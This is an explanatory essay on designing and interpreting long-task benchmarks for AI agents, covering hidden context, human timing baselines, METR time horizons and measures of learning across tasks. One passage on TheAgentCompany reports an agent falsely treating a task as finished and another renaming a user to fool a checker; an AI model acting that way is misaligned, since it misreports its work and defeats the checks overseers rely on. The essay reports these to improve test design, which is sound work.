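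The result is in the expected direction, but it mixes two difficulties. An agent that isn't told where to look can still search the files, but it may have no way to find out what format the client wants. A drop in performance shows a weakness in the agent when it could have found the missing information, but may only show that the request was incomplete when it couldn't. Expert graders rated 89% of the full prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear as they would expect at work, so the short prompts may be vaguer than most real requests. The comparison also doesn't include people working from the same short prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, private software or talking to others, so even the short prompts test only a small part of job context.

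The payroll firm should check that the candidate can still find the information in each sentence it removes from a request. For example, it can remove "Sort by department" if the folder contains the finance manager's replies to earlier reports and those replies show that she wants them sorted that way.

Adding more documents also has a downside. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions the same and increased the amount of material the agent had to work through. In one task, the agent collects the details of all a student's final exams from a course website and an inbox and enters them in a spreadsheet. A generator can add courses, announcements and irrelevant mail until the material the agent would need to read reaches a chosen size. *LOCA-bench* used 15 such tasks at seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five variations of each task at every size. A program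 checked whether the final result was entirely correct.

Claude-4.5-Opus succeeded 96% of the time at 8,000 tokens, 65% at 64,000 and 15% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 started lower, at 72%, but did better at 256,000, with 21%. Newer models may hold up better. How the agents failed is more useful to a designer than the exact figures. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most of them read no more even when more was available, and they also forgot instructions and slightly altered facts as they worked.

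Two other things probably contribute to the fall. Claude's context window held 200,000 tokens, so at the largest size it lost the earliest material, though Gemini-3-Flash had room for a million and still scored only 17%. A student with more courses may also have more exams, and a single wrong entry fails the task. An agent that gets each exam right 99% of the time would complete a list of 20 without error in 82% of attempts, but a list of 200 in only 13%. If the larger tasks do include more exams, the score would fall because of the extra work as well as the extra text.

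The payroll firm can borrow the method and avoid this complication by adding only irrelevant tickets. If an agent passes ten tasks with a slim folder but only six with the whole archive, its problem is the volume of text, and writing more manuals would make it worse. Zeng and colleagues also found that managing the context window better, such as by clearing old tool results, raised scores substantially. The firm should therefore run this comparison in the harness it plans to use.

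Documents give away answers when the person who assembles the folder has seen the tasks. For example, a page headed "What to do when the depot's file is late" would let the system copy the answer to task 5. Someone who does not know the tasks should choose the documents, or the firm can export everything that existed on the morning the first ticket arrived. The firm also has to disguise the salaries and bank details in payroll records. If it gives every employee a unique surname in the process, the two Jensens can no longer be confused, and the test becomes easier without anyone noticing.

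### A long work history

A work history is less organized than a folder of manuals because it contains everything somebody did, in order, with the useful discoveries scattered among routine activity. Horizon, a benchmark of learning on the job, uses such histories. According to orinlabs' *Horizon sample set*, the average history in Horizon's private tasks is about 30 million tokens long, nearly 30 times the largest context window in LOCA-bench. An agent cannot fit that much in its context window at once, so it has to search the history or condense it into notes. It can process the history before the task starts.

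In the published example, an agent once tried to download a file with a program called curl, found that curl was broken on that machine and used wget instead. The record of this takes up a few lines among hundreds of days of unrelated work. The agent now has to download another file, and it earns the reward if it tries wget first. Horizon also measures speed and cost, and it scores the model and harness as one system.

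Most models try curl first by default, so orinlabs treats a departure from that habit as a sign of learning. This is reasonable for most models, but one that already prefers wget would pass without learning anything. A better check is to run the task again with those lines cut from the history. If an agent picks wget in nine runs out of ten with the lines and four out of ten without them, the lines account for only about five of the nine successes. The example also has low stakes, since an agent can rediscover a broken program in a second. For a payroll test, the designer should prefer facts that take longer to rediscover, such as which Jensen to ring, because an agent that rings the wrong one could lose half a day.

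A record of past work is a better way to convey conventions than a manual, but an agent may have to infer a convention from what people never did. For example, in eleven years of changes to the overtime code, nobody made one in the two days before a pay run. No single entry contains the rule against changing the code then, so the agent has to look across many entries to find it.

Reading all 30 million tokens at $3 per million costs $90, or $1,080 if the agent starts over for each of the twelve tasks. Collecting the history and removing private information usually costs more. Leaks are also harder to find than in a folder, because the programmer's real solution to each ticket appears later in the archive, and she may have discussed it with a colleague weeks before the ticket arrived. A cut-off date removes the solution but not the discussion, so somebody has to search for that separately.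 Orinlabs keeps most of Horizon private so that developers cannot tune their systems to it, and the payroll firm should do the same with its tasks.

### Colleagues to ask

A new employee who doesn't know something usually asks. Testing whether an AI agent does this requires someone it can ask, and a real colleague would have to spend a lot of time answering. If the agent asks a programmer 15 questions per run and each takes her five minutes, 20 runs take 25 hours of her time. Her answers will also vary from one run to the next.

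Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, used AI models instead. They built an imaginary software company with its own code store, file server, project planner and chat program, and staffed it with simulated colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The agent can message any of them. In a later revision of the paper, the best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30% of the 175 tasks. It completed 29% of the tasks that needed the chat program, so talking to colleagues was not its main obstacle. Agents have improved a great deal since, but some of the failures are still worth designing for.

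In one task, an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom to introduce itself to next, and Alex suggested Chen Xinyi. The agent never wrote to her but treated the task as finished. In another, an agent could not find the person it needed to question, so it renamed a different user to match. A checker that looked only at the name on the conversation would have passed the agent. The tester should check account numbers and take away the agent's permission to rename users.

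Simulated colleagues are cheap to run. Xu and colleagues put the cost of an exchange at no more than $0.024, so 15 questions cost at most 36 cents. Building the simulated company, however, took 20 people more than two months and about 3,000 hours, or 17 hours per task. Others can reuse the company. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) adopted it for its own benchmark, partly because it is closer to real applications than other test environments are.

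The reliability of the simulated staff is less certain. Xu and colleagues examined an early version of all 41 tasks that involved them and found one run with a problem, which they traced to an ambiguous instruction and fixed. But when Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, he said she was on the frontend team, while the company's staff list gives her job as human resources manager. Either that task gave Alex different information or the model made it up. The mistake did no harm there, but if a simulated colleague gave a payroll candidate the wrong Jensen's job title, the candidate would lose marks for the colleague's error.

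The instructions for some tasks also reveal whom to ask. In a tax-form task, three of the eight points are for contacting the right finance director about two ambiguous questions, but the instructions name him. The task therefore tests whether the agent asks, but not whether it knows whom to ask. To avoid this, the payroll firm's request for task 5 should mention only that the depot's file is late.

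A simulated colleague can also know too much. If one model plays both Jensens from a single set of notes, the candidate may get an answer from the Jensen who shouldn't know it. Each character should have only the facts that person would know, along with an instruction not to do the candidate's work. Before the test, someone should try to talk the characters into giving away the answers. Naur's argument implies that even well-made characters can pass on only what the designer managed to write in their notes. The candidate may therefore need an hour with the programmer herself to learn the reasons behind the overtime code.

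### Context earned in earlier tasks

The remaining way is to give the candidate the context only through the work, as the links between the twelve tasks do. This tests more directly than the other ways whether the candidate notices what will matter later, keeps it and applies it. But it is slow and expensive, because the tester has to run the tasks in order and people have to work through the whole sequence before anyone knows how long the last task takes. As with any linked tasks, answers can leak through code comments and resets.

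The firm mixes all four. Candidates start with a written handover and the records up to the day before task 1, including two years of the programmer's tickets. They can message simulated versions of both Jensens, the finance manager and two others. None of these sources includes the fact that the depot's clock is slow, so candidates have to discover it in task 2.

Comparing human times then shows whether the sequence works as intended. On task 1, an ordinary pay run, a newcomer needs 12 hours and an incumbent 4, a context ratio of 3. On task 12, the December pay run, the newcomer needs 6 hours and the incumbent 5, a ratio of 1.2. The year-end work makes December harder for the incumbent, yet the newcomer finishes it in half the time the first pay run took. The newcomer's extra time has therefore fallen from eight hours to one. Over the whole sequence, the newcomer takes 90 hours and the incumbent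 60, and task 1 accounts for more than a quarter of the 30-hour difference.

The ratio may have fallen because the newcomer has picked up most of the context a pay run requires, or because task 12 needs less context than task 1. To find out, the firm gives task 12 to a second newcomer, who has the handover and all the correct files but has not done the other eleven tasks. If this person needs 13 hours, the ratio is 2.6, and most of the fall comes from doing the earlier tasks. If they need 7, the ratio is 1.4, and task 12 would have been fairly easy for any newcomer.

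The remaining 20% may be due to context that the newcomer still lacks, perhaps of the kind Naur had in mind, or the newcomer may just work more slowly. Timing both people on a programming exercise from outside the firm would help separate the two explanations. If the newcomer takes 1.2 times as long there too, task 12 gives no sign of missing context.

Suppose the second newcomer does need 13 hours. Task 12 then takes 5 hours for an incumbent, 6 for someone who has done the first eleven tasks, and 13 for someone who has not. An agent that keeps nothing between tasks is like the person who needed 13. If the agent succeeds and the firm credits it with a six-hour task, the firm understates what it did. If the agent fails, the firm may blame its payroll skills when the real problem is that it remembers nothing from the earlier tasks.

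## Timing people on long work

The payroll firm says its twelve tasks take an incumbent 60 hours and a newcomer 90, and it has to time people to get those figures. Timing them can easily cost more than testing the agent. Epoch AI relied on wide estimates instead for MirrorCode. The payroll firm wants more precise figures, so it has to decide whom to time, what tools they may use, how to pay them, when to stop them, and what to do about those who give up.

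### Whom to time

The firm should time both incumbents and newcomers. Forecasts about jobs need people who know the code, as tuesdaybornwhale argues, and an incumbent's time shows how much of her work an agent would save. The firm also needs a newcomer's time to compare the agent with someone it might hire.

The firm has only one person in this job, and she solved these same tickets last year. Her times will be too short if she remembers the answers. The firm can check for this by timing her on a few similar tickets she has never seen.

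Outside contractors can serve as newcomers if they get the same handover and could plausibly have applied for the job. The firm should advertise for them as it would for the job, because contractors recruited through its programmers' friends may be faster than the people it could hire.

The same people should also do every task. If the people who take the long tasks work 1.5 times as fast as those who take the short ones, a 30-hour task is recorded as 20 hours. A task sequence avoids this because each newcomer does all twelve tasks.

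### Which tools they may use

METR gives people and AI systems the same instructions, the same place to submit an answer and the same scoring program, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian describe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The payroll firm should do the same, and should also give newcomers the same simulated colleagues and resets as the agent.

Whether to allow AI assistance is a harder choice. If newcomers can use an AI agent, their times depend partly on the agent and will fall whenever a better one comes out. If they can't, the firm is timing a way of working that many programmers have abandoned and some will refuse to return to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this problem in a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to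 speed up that work. Others now run agents on several tasks at once, so it is unclear how many hours to count toward each task.

The firm should time people working without AI, because their hours are meant to be a fixed baseline for measuring AI. But its actual choice is probably between an agent and a programmer who uses AI, so it could also time one or two extra newcomers with AI tools and report their hours separately.

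The firm has to define what counts as an hour of work, because a two-week task includes nights, lunches and waiting for replies. It should count the time a contractor would normally bill for and log waiting separately.

### How to pay them

Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly. Witkin raises this objection to the human times for HCAST, the collection of software tasks that supplies most of METR's suite. METR paid engineers $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses based on the average time everyone spent on the task. Anyone who completed the task received half their hourly rate times that average, and whoever finished fastest received a further bonus of the full rate times that average.

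Suppose the rate is $100 an hour and the average time is six hours. An engineer who finishes fastest, in four hours, earns $400 + $300 + $600 = $1,300. One who finishes in five hours but isn't the fastest earns $800, and could make $1,100 by stretching the job to eight. So Witkin is right about an engineer who can't finish fastest and has no other work. But an engineer with plenty of other tasks waiting does better by finishing and moving on, because the five-hour job pays $160 an hour and the eight-hour job only $137.50.

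That engineer also has a reason to abandon a task that is going badly. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* confirms that METR allowed and encouraged people to drop tasks when they were making no progress. The scheme could therefore lengthen the times of people who finish while leading those who would have taken longest to quit.

A task sequence shouldn't offer a prize for speed, because a newcomer who rushes through task 1 may not bother to learn which Jensen to ring. The payroll firm could pay $85 an hour plus a fixed $1,350 for finishing all twelve tasks to an acceptable standard. Someone who takes 90 hours would earn $9,000, or $100 an hour. The fixed payment rewards people for staying to the end, though the hourly pay still gives them some reason to go slowly.

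### When to stop them, and what to do about those who give up

METR stopped most people at about eight hours and averaged only the times of successful attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks* points out that this makes the averages too low, especially for hard tasks.

Suppose ten people try a task with an eight-hour limit. Five finish, in 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours. The other five would have needed 10, 12, 14, 16 and 20 hours. METR uses the geometric mean, which multiplies n times together and takes the nth root, so that one very slow person has less influence. The geometric mean is 5.8 hours for the five who finished and would have been 9.0 hours for all ten.

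Now suppose the task takes everyone twice as long. Only the fastest person finishes within the limit, so the recorded time is 8.0 hours, up only 37%, while the true time is 18.1 hours. Using a time limit and counting only successes therefore compresses the long end of the scale, which is the end that matters for a test of long work.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised AI models' time horizons by 28 to 47%.

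The simplest remedy is to record an unfinished attempt as "more than eight hours" instead of deleting it. In the first version of the example, the firm would know that the median time for all ten people was at least eight hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can produce an estimate from such records. It assumes that people who leave would have needed about as long as those who were still working at that point. This is reasonable for someone who catches flu, but not for someone who leaves because they are stuck, so the firm should record why each person stopped.

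Failed attempts can also be used to measure how reliable people are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to people as well as to AI models, and looks for the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. This approach has the advantage of accounting for how often people fail, which METR's horizon does not. But a person who drops a task to earn more elsewhere might have been able to finish it. Counting such cases as failures makes people look less reliable than they are, and the AI models look better by comparison.

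If the limit were three times the incumbent's hours, about half of newcomers would run out of time on task 1, because a typical newcomer needs that long. The firm should first let one newcomer work through the sequence without a limit, and then allow the others about two and a half times as long as that person took on each task. If someone reaches the limit, the firm installs a correct result and lets them continue, as it does for the agent. Otherwise, if someone ran out of time on task 2, the firm would lose their times for the ten tasks that follow.

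### How METR's longest tasks got their times

At $100 an hour, four human attempts at a half-hour task cost $200, while four attempts at a 30-hour task cost $12,000. This expense limits how many long tasks have measured human times, as METR's suites show. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14.

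According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the suite's 228 tasks (about 66) use an expert's estimate because METR had no measured time or judged it invalid. Estimates cover 84% of the long tasks and roughly 20% of the others.

Some of these estimates came from people with a financial interest in them. In *Notes on the Long Tasks*, a task designer says that nobody METR timed completed his task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester he had recruited. The designer and the playtester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The designer says they were both honest, but that he does not trust the estimates in general.

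Cotra (2026), who works at METR, takes a similar view in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She does not take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, partly because the times for longer tasks are more often guesses.

Changing the task suite also changed the results for the same models. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human time for 26 more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration may be due to the choice of tasks.

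The *Progress Report* acknowledges that even this suite was nearly too easy within weeks, so METR needed longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that the tasks METR added in November 2026 were estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers estimating difficulty and timing people in the same appendix.

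Errors in the estimated times for the longest tasks can distort a trend even if every shorter time is correct. Suppose the best model's true horizon grows from 4 hours to 16 in a year, which is two doublings, or one every six months. If the estimates for long tasks are double the true times, the second horizon is measured as 32 hours. The horizon then appears to have doubled three times, or once every four months. If the estimates are too low, growth looks slower than it was.

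### Witkin's criticism of the human sample

Witkin also objects to the measured times. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its employees' professional network. In all, 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks. The time-horizon study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of those tasks, about three per task. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalise from three people in one social circle to all software engineers.

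The objection combines random errors in individual human times with an error shared by all of them. Timing three people per task gives an imprecise human time for each task, but the random errors partly cancel across a suite. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the confidence intervals around the models' horizons widened by only 14%. Errors don't cancel if everyone METR recruits is unusually fast. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

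An error that scales every human time by the same factor makes little difference to the trend. The formula for an agent's chance of success depends on t/h, the task's human time divided by the agent's horizon. If every human time should be twice as long, every horizon doubles too, and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. He could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would bias the times for long tasks more than those for short ones.

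Witkin's criticism is therefore fairly weak against METR's claims about the pace of progress, but much stronger against treating a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an ordinary engineer's work. Employers usually want to know how long the work would take an ordinary engineer, so they have more reason than METR to worry about the sample.

In January, METR (2026) warned that speculating about horizons of months or years is risky, because its tasks are self-contained and most work of that length involves collaboration. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

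The closest thing to a reply to the criticism of the sample is METR's comparison of several fields, in which other benchmarks show similar trends. When readers raised this with Witkin, he replied in a comment on Transformer, which published his article, that many of the human times in those benchmarks are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks. He argues that the benchmarks therefore share METR's weaknesses and cannot confirm its results. He is right that they add little evidence about the level, but similar trends from separately guessed times are still some evidence about the pace.

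### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

A horizon also assumes that a task which takes people longer is harder for AI, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They wrote the chance of success p as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get harder, and f converts a task's human time t into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible smooth curve, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises.

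The curve is close to a straight line over most of its length, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI models than a two-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The evidence for the bend is good but limited. Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curve to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on others. The curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference could have been due to chance. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

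They also assume that METR measured the human times well. If the times between 2 and 30 minutes are especially noisy, the tasks will be partly in the wrong order, and the curve will look flatter than it should. The curve may also look flat because people spend the first several minutes of any short task reading the instructions and opening files, which takes an AI model seconds. Timing these minutes separately would help show which explanation is right.

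Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks of up to about 30 hours, so their results do not show how human time relates to AI success on longer tasks. The curve could flatten again, in which case a jump from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon would mean little, or it could become steeper. They warn that checks which assume a straight line would not detect either change. The relationship also varies by field, and they cite studies that found human time a poor guide to AI success in understanding video and across a broad range of paid work.

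Even within the payroll firm, time and difficulty can diverge. Copying the clerk's timesheets is never difficult, but it takes longer than the incumbent needs for the whole test. The firm has too few tasks to fit a curve, but it can run several agents of different strength, rank the twelve tasks by how often the agents succeed, and compare this with the ranking by human time. If the two rankings have little in common, the firm should report success task by task and not convert the result into hours.

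### Cheaper sources of human time

Most organisations that need times for long tasks do not measure them. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, but the task lengths are also estimates. Errors in those lengths would put some tasks in the wrong time range. The rise would still be evidence of improvement if the estimators worked the same way all year and the mix of tasks stayed similar.

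*WeirdML Time Horizons* used AI models to estimate how long people would take. Its horizons doubled about every five months, which its discussion describes as fairly consistent with METR's seven. The two estimates cover different periods, and METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or a little over four months. As with Witkin's objection, a similar trend does not show that the hours themselves are right.

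The payroll firm could also use its own records, which cost almost nothing and come from real working conditions. These invented figures for task 3, the program that compares two pay runs, show how much the sources can differ:

| Source | Time for task 3 | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Six newcomers, timed | 8 hours | Few people, who may differ from those the firm would hire |
| The programmer's estimate | 5 hours | She imagines doing it herself, with all her context |
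| Her ticket | 11 days from opening to closing | It includes waiting and other work |
| An AI model's estimate | 3 hours | The model may judge by what is easy for AI |

The last problem is particularly awkward in a test of AI. If a model underestimates how long people take on tasks that AI finds easy, those tasks will look short, and the agent will appear to fail only on long ones. The fitted curve will look convincing even though the estimated human times partly reflect what AI can do.

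The firm can make estimates more useful by comparing some of them with measured times. Suppose the programmer's estimates for four tasks total 18 hours, but newcomers take 30. The firm can then multiply her other estimates by 30/18, or about 1.7. This works only if the four tasks are similar in length to the others. METR could not rely on such a correction for its long tasks, because nearly all its measured times are for shorter ones.

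### What $54,000 buys

Six newcomers who each work 90 hours at $100 an hour cost the payroll firm

6 × 90 × $100 = $54,000

for one sequence. This assumes that nobody leaves. If one newcomer in five gives up halfway, the firm has to start 7.5 people on average to get six who finish. The 1.5 who leave add 1.5 × 45 × $100 = $6,750, for a total of $60,750.

Timing three people instead of six would save $27,000 but make the estimate much less precise. If the six newcomers' typical time is 90 hours and individuals typically differ from it by a factor of 1.4, the 95% interval runs from 63 to 128 hours. With three people and the same typical time and spread, it runs from 39 to 208 hours, because there are fewer times to average and less evidence of how much newcomers vary. If the incumbent's 60 hours are correct, the context ratio is between 1.1 and 2.1 with six newcomers and between 0.7 and 3.5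 with three. With only three, the firm could not be sure that newcomers are slower than the incumbent.

The smaller group would still show whether people speed up. The newcomers need half as long for task 12 as for task 1, and comparing each person's two times largely removes differences in general speed. If the improvement typically varies between people by a factor of 1.2, timing three people would place it between 1.3 and 3.1 times as fast, which is a wide range but clearly an improvement.

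The firm could instead keep six people and give each of them half the sequence. But the three who started at task 7 would have to learn the workplace first, so their times would overstate how long the later tasks take someone who has done the earlier ones. The firm also couldn't compare one person's times on the first and last tasks in the sequence.

Using estimates alone would cost far less, at $1,600 for two experts to spend a day each on the twelve tasks, but the firm couldn't tell how wrong the estimates were. If it can afford only $27,000, it should have three people do the whole sequence and report the range of 39 to 208 hours wherever it reports the 90-hour figure.

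## Measuring learning from one task to the next

Newcomers get faster as they work through the payroll firm's tasks, and the firm wants to know whether an agent improves too. If the agent passes task 12, the December pay run, the firm can't tell from the score whether the agent used what it found out in the eleven earlier tasks or was already skilled enough to pass without them.

Comparing scores on early and late tasks is not enough to show whether an agent has learned, because the tasks may differ in difficulty. Scores can rise without any learning if the later tasks are easier, or fall despite a great deal of learning if they are harder.

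### Learning gain

To separate learning from starting skill, the firm runs the same agent on the same task with and without its retained state, and subtracts:

learning gain = score with retained state − score without it

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning this way in six kinds of work. A task's difficulty for a particular agent affects both scores, so it cancels out. In one test, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database stores prices needs fewer queries and so scores higher. Similarly, the payroll firm can measure gains in time or spending as well as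 in success.

Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = learning gain / (maximum score − score without retained state)

An agent that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. One that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 gains only 0.10, but its normalised gain is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. Normalised gain is fairer to strong agents, which have less room to improve, but it can make a small improvement near the top look impressive. The firm should report both the raw and normalised gains.

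The agent that learns most may not be the best choice for the job. When Asawa and colleagues gave two models a notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 18% and GPT-5.4 had only 8%. GPT-5.4 still scored higher, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Runs without retained state make a test more expensive, and some researchers save money by sharing them. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) compares every learning method with the average of the same five runs without memory. If those runs happen to go badly, every method's gain rises by the same amount, so the ranking of the methods doesn't change. But the shared runs all use one set-up, so a method that also makes the agent check its work more carefully would get credit for learning even if the checking alone produced the improvement.

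### Transfer and retention

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed the standard measures of transfer in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), for neural networks trained on one task after another. They start from a table of scores R(i, j), where R(i, j) is the score on task j just after the learner has finished task i. For T tasks,

forward transfer = average of R(j−1, j) − b(j), for j = 2 to T

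backward transfer = average of R(T, j) − R(j, j), for j = 1 to T−1

Here b(j) is the score on task j before any learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took this score from an untrained network, and for an agent it is the score without retained state. Forward transfer is the average learning gain over every task after the first. Backward transfer compares the learner's score on an old task at the end of the sequence with its score just after finishing that task. A negative value means later work made the learner worse at the old task.

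To measure backward transfer, the payroll firm needs to end with new versions of task 2, because the agent may have saved the answer to the original. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, separates three increasingly demanding cases: repeating almost the same task, solving a new variant of it, and applying what the agent learned to a different task. For the payroll firm, these could be a second question about the depot's clock, a query about an employee whose hours are wrong for another reason, and the correction of overtime for shifts that cross midnight. If the agent improves only on the clock question, it has probably learned little more than the stored answer.

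The survey also gives a measure of retention:

retention = learning gain after later work / learning gain immediately after learning

Suppose an agent solves 70% of new hours-tracing problems just after task 2, and 40% without its state (these figures are invented). Its gain is 0.30. After task 12 it solves 58% of similar problems, so its gain has fallen to 0.18 and retention is 0.18 / 0.30, or 60%. Backward transfer for this skill is 0.58 − 0.70, or −0.12. Retention of 60% means the agent kept that share of its initial gain and lost the rest. The ratio isn't meaningful if there was no initial gain.

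For an agent that keeps notes, the number of tasks between the two measurements usually matters more than the number of days. Notes don't deteriorate over time, but newer ones can push an old one so far down the search results that the agent no longer finds it. The firm should therefore record how many tasks and notes came between the measurements.

### What to wipe and what to compare

Before wiping the agent's state, the tester has to decide what counts as part of that state. The overtime code from task 6 must stay, because nobody could do task 7 without it. A workable rule is to keep whatever a replacement would inherit if the agent left, such as the payroll code and the sent mail, and to delete the agent's private notes, saved procedures and conversation records. Every run of a task should also start from the same correct workspace. Otherwise, an error in the overtime code might affect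 one run and not the other.

A run with the state wiped is the most important control, but it leaves other explanations open.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same agent with its state wiped | The agent could already do the task |
| The same agent with state from an unrelated job | Any previous work would have helped as much |
| The same tasks in another order | The gain depends on one convenient sequence |

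For the unrelated job, the firm could have the agent maintain a dental practice's booking software for as many tasks as it has done at the payroll firm, and then give it the payroll task. Some lessons from the dental practice, such as running the tests before handing in work, apply anywhere. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) argues that memories from other fields may be very useful to coding agents, and that researchers have mostly tested memory within the field it came from.

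In the invented payroll test, the agent's average success rate on tasks 7 to 12 is 0.55 with its retained state, 0.40 with its state wiped, and 0.42 with state from the unrelated job at the dental practice. The learning gain is 0.15, of which 0.02 comes from experience of any job and 0.13 is specific to the payroll firm. Without the dental practice comparison, the firm would have credited all 0.15 to what the agent learned about payroll.

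The 0.02 could also be a net effect, with general lessons from the dental practice adding 0.05 and its irrelevant notes distracting the agent and taking away 0.03. The 0.13 advantage of payroll experience over dental experience would then include the 0.03 lost to distraction, and payroll knowledge alone would add only 0.10. How much to trust differences of this size also depends on the number of runs and on how strongly scores on the linked tasks are correlated.

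Changing the task order shows whether the agent can use what it learned a while ago. If task 7 always comes straight after task 6, the agent may do well because the overtime code is still recent in its context window. The links between tasks limit what the firm can move, but the database update in task 8 doesn't depend on the overtime code and could come between tasks 6 and 7. If the gain on task 7 then disappeared, the agent would have been relying on recent text rather than on anything it had kept. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs per system and let the order of the problems vary between runs.

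A memory system may also help only because it lets the agent read more or work longer. The survey recommends comparing it with an agent that sees the complete history and with one that has the same computing budget. The complete history is surprisingly hard to beat. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 25% when it kept the whole conversation, the best of any system, and 18% when it kept a notepad. But most of those sequences contained only tens of problems, and a year of payroll work would not fit in a context window. For the equal-budget comparison, *Hippo* (2026) suggests letting the agent without memory retry the task. If the firm's agent spends $4 per task writing and searching its notes, the version without notes should have $4 for another attempt.

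### Learning in notes and learning in weights

An agent can keep what it learns as written notes or as changes to its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Notes are easy to inspect, and the firm can correct or delete a single one, but they help only if the agent finds the right note and applies it. A change to the weights needs no lookup and may carry over to situations that no note describes. But it takes more computation, can damage other abilities, and makes it hard to remove a single fact. The last problem would matter if a former employee asked the payroll firm to delete her bank details.

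To wipe the state, the tester clears the files if the agent learns through notes, or restores the original model if it learns through changes to its weights. With notes, the tester can also run the agent with writing or reading switched off to find out which is failing. An agent that uses both notes and weight changes needs four runs to separate their effects: with neither, with notes only, with changed weights only, and with both.

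*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these four. The system it describes, also called MetaClaw, writes a short instruction after a failure and adds relevant instructions to the model's prompt on later tasks. It can also retrain part of the model while the user is asleep or in a meeting. To test the system, the researchers built MetaClaw-Bench, which simulates 44 workdays of office tasks on a computer. One part has 346 questions over 30 days, and the other has 588 over 14 days. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for a file that must pass every automatic check. After each question, the agent receives feedback on its answer.

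The table shows the percentage of files that passed every check.

| Model and retained state | 30-day part | 14-day part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 14.7% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, written instructions | 17.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, none | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, written instructions | 2.0% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, written instructions and changed weights | 16.5% | 51.9% |

Written instructions helped most in the 14-day part, where the usual difficulty was following a convention such as a date format. In one case, the agent learned on day 2 to back up a file before changing it, and applied the rule to a different file on day 19. In the 30-day part, the files required many dependent steps, and Kimi-K2.5 improved only after its weights changed. Xia and colleagues write that instructions alone left completion in that part unchanged for both models, but their figures show a small rise for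 GPT-5.2.

Retraining clearly improved results beyond what the instructions achieved alone, but Xia and colleagues did not test retraining without the instructions, so it is unclear whether the instructions were necessary. It is also unclear how much of the improvement was specific to the simulated workplace. Kimi-K2.5 became slightly worse at multiple-choice questions after retraining, which suggests that the training had moved it towards completing files in general. Training it on files from an unrelated workplace would show how much of the gain was general. Xia and colleagues also tested their own method on a benchmark they had built for it.

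MetaClaw-Bench shows why an agent's scores over time should be compared with those of an agent that doesn't learn. The tasks in its 30-day part got harder, so accuracy fell from often above 50% in the first ten days to mostly below 30% in the last six, with or without learning. Without that comparison, the decline would look like forgetting. The written instructions helped most from day 11 to day 22, because the earlier tasks were easy enough without them and the last ones were too hard for them to help much.

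### The Continual Learning Exam

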